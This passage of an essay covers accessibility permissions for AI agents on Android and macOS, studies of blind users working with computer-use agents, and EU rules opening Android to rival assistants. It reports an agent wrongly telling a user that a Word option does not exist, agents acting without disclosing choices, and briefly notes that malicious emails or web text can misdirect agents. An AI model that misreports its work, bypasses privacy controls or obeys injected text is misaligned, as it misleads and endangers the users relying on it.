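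The demand affected some popular apps. 9to5Google reported at the time that the password manager LastPass used the service to find password fields in other apps, and that Tasker used it to automate actions. The blog post *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) complained that Google hadn't defined "disabilities". The omission mattered for people such as a Tasker user with arthritis who has reduced a ten-tap task to one tap. She may not think of herself as disabled, and Tasker's developer didn't write it specifically for her.

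PhoneArena's *Google to remove apps that use Accessibility Services* objected that if the access is a security risk, apps for disabled people carry the risk too and shouldn't be exempt. A good purpose doesn't make an app safer, and an attacker who took over a screen reader could steal as much as one who took over Tasker. But the risk is worth accepting for screen readers because a blind person can't use the phone without one, while most Tasker users can do their taps by hand.

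By 17 November, Google had granted LastPass a reprieve and described its plans for Autofill, a feature of Android 8 that lets a password manager fill in login forms without using the accessibility service. In early December, it paused the 30-day deadline for everyone while it studied "responsible and innovative uses" of the service. In its email to developers, which Android Police (2017) published, Google asked them to make a case for uses unrelated to disability. In the meantime, they had to tell users why their apps needed each accessibility capability.

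The ban failed mainly because Google was taking away useful apps' access before giving them another way to work. Autofill gave password managers an alternative, since they mainly need access to login forms. Tasker had no replacement because it has to press buttons in apps whose developers never planned for that. Google's lasting rules, introduced in 2021, let apps like Tasker keep using the accessibility service.

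Google has since again banned AI agents from using Android's accessibility service, with an exemption for verified accessibility tools. In its *Policy announcement* (2025), Google argues that apps that plan and act autonomously through the service can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

### When a disabled person uses an agent

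An agent could help a blind person most in software designed for sighted people. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested this with OLLA, a Windows agent they built to work with screen readers. Eight blind people used it on their own computers for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, most often Microsoft Office programs. OLLA sent GPT-5 a screenshot and the accessibility tree, then carried out the model's actions through UI Automation.

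GPT-5 completed 52.5% of the commands and part of another 34.3%. Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models, which completed between 37.9% and 48.5%. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The study gives a margin of about three points either way for GPT-5, but the real uncertainty is larger because that margin treats the commands as independent, although they came from only eight people.

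Some of the failures would be especially hard for a blind user to catch. When one participant asked for custom margins in Word, the agent didn't find the option and reported that it didn't exist. A sighted user might notice the option in the menu, but a blind user would have to search for it with her screen reader, which is the work she was trying to avoid. In another case, the agent chose PDF as the export format but never pressed the final "Save" button.

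Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, so the success rate covers only the tasks they were willing to give it. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Several wanted the agent to explain a menu or dialog so that they could do the task themselves.

*Morae* (2025) describes a similar problem with an agent that didn't ask enough. Four blind or low-vision people used browser agents for a week and made 638 requests. In one example, the agent had to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart and chose one without mentioning that there were several options. A sighted user could have seen the alternatives on the page.

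Supervising an agent is harder for people who don't use a mouse. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, recorded blind, low-vision and sighted people doing 60 everyday tasks. They point out that agents click and type much as sighted people do, so a sighted person can follow along and take over. Making the agent work more like a disabled user didn't solve this, and its success rate fell to 41.67% when it could use only the keyboard and to 28.3% with a screen magnifier.

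An assistant that only gives advice could avoid some of these risks. In *From Struggle to Success* (2026), three experienced blind users, including a contributor to an open-source screen reader, tried a prototype that offers guidance during computer tasks. Three people are too few to show how well such guidance works, but some of OLLA's users asked for this kind of help. An advice-only assistant has to read the screen but not click, so it would need less access if operating systems offered a read-only permission.

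If someone made an Android version of OLLA, it would probably pass Google's test for assistive technology, because OLLA's developers built it for blind people. ChatGPT would fail because it serves everyone. Yet both could use the same model to press the same buttons, and a malicious email could misdirect either one, so classifying an agent by its intended users doesn't show how much damage it could do.

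For most blind users, the agent doesn't need a screen reader's access. A blind user who limits her agent to Word still has NVDA or VoiceOver for everything else. Letting users choose which apps the agent can access, and having it ask before important steps, is also close to what OLLA's participants wanted. The questions have to work with her screen reader, and they will take her longer to hear than a sighted person takes to read them. A blue indicator in the menu bar won't help her unless VoiceOver announces it.

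But if someone can't use her hands and operates her Mac mainly through an agent, keeping the agent out of System Settings keeps her out too. She needs to be able to give the agent access to the whole Mac, whether or not its developer built it for disabled people. These four studies focus on blind and low-vision users, so they provide little evidence about how she would use an agent or which failures would hurt her most.

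An operating system could try to identify disabled users instead of classifying programs, but then a disabled person might have to prove her disability to Apple or Google to use her own computer. If she only had to say she was disabled, a scammer could coach a victim to say the same. Letting any adult grant full access after a clear warning avoids asking about disability, but people who don't need that access could grant it too.

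### Utilities and company software

Many programs that aren't assistive technology also need access to every app, but for something quite limited. A list of chosen apps would affect them in different ways:

| Software | What it needs | What happens with a short list of apps |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Window manager | The position and size of every window | It can't arrange the apps left off |
| Text expander | The user's typing, and a way to insert text | Abbreviations stop working in some apps |
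| Password manager | Login forms | Little changes if the system has a good autofill feature |
| Test tool | Control of the app under test | It works, but someone has to approve it on each test machine |
| Company security agent | Whatever the company monitors | It misses activity in unlisted apps |

A window manager needs access to every app, so a system where users choose which apps a tool can control suits it poorly. Its user will probably grant full control, which includes her email and passwords. A permission to move windows without reading their contents would suit it much better. A text expander also needs to work in every app and would benefit from a narrower permission, but the access to typing it requires is dangerous in itself. For these tools, Apple's new setting adds warnings without offering a narrower permission that works.

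Company software can need even less access. In *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, a developer says his team's monitoring program uses the accessibility API only to read the title of the front window. The rest of the program works without special permissions. But the permission that lets it detect that an employee has a spreadsheet open would also let it read the spreadsheet and type in it.

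The companies complain that employees can now turn such software off. This complaint is reasonable for a program that stops customer records from leaking, such as Digital Guardian, but weaker for one that records how staff spend their day. Apple's purpose categories don't distinguish between these two kinds of program.

A developer in the same thread also found a fault in the fifth beta of macOS 27. After he turned his program's accessibility switch off and on again, macOS reported that the program had permission, but its attempts to read other apps failed without an error. A later tester found that switching the permission back on restored access. If this happened to a disabled user's screen reader, it could stop speaking while System Settings showed no problem.

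### Rival assistants and European law

A platform owner can build its assistant into the operating system, while rivals have to ask for access. On a Mac, for example, ChatGPT's users have to get past Apple's warnings, but Siri AI's users don't.

The economics think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that phones make this advantage stronger because people usually carry only one, and a rival assistant can reach them only through that phone's operating system. Ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, so Bruegel supports rules that apply in advance.

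According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to give competing AI services the same access to Android features as its own services have. On 16 July 2026, the Commission adopted binding measures for 11 of those features. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) names Gemini as an example of the services that rivals should be able to compete with.

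The decision will let users start a rival assistant by voice and have it act in apps for them, according to Siddiqui's *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (2026). Google has until July 2027 to make the changes, as Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants* reports. The Commission's draft also required free access, documented interfaces and technical help for developers, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission reviews Android DMA rules on interoperability*.

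Google warns that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety guardrails in the hardware and risk a security catastrophe. Android has had banking malware for years, and criminals would like the same permissions, so the concern is serious. Google can inspect and repair its own assistant, but not every other company's AI service. However, malicious text on a web page could mislead Gemini as well as a rival, so the danger justifies strict checks on both.

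The final decision makes some concessions to Google. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, counts 12 features in the decision, one more than the Commission does, and finds that five are now "restricted", meaning that rivals need to pass a certification run by Google to use them. Google will therefore help decide which of its competitors are safe enough to use these features. An independent certifier would avoid that conflict of interest, though it would need detailed knowledge of Android from Google.

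Equal-access rules could also reduce access for everyone. A month before the decision, Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argued that Google could comply most easily by withdrawing Gemini's integration from the EU. According to the same post, Apple isn't shipping Siri AI there in iOS 27 because it expects the Commission to find the feature non-compliant. If other companies did the same, a European who can't use her hands would lose a built-in assistant, and rivals would gain nothing.

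If Google opens the features, agents will have a supported way to act in Android apps, as password managers did once Autofill arrived. Google's ban on agents using the accessibility service would then be easier to defend, because developers would have an alternative.

The decision doesn't help rivals on the Mac. The Commission put Android, iOS and Windows on its list of regulated operating systems in 2023 and added iPadOS in 2024, but it didn't include macOS either time. Apple could still treat rivals more equally, without weakening any protection, by showing the same warnings and list of chosen apps for Siri AI as it does for ChatGPT.
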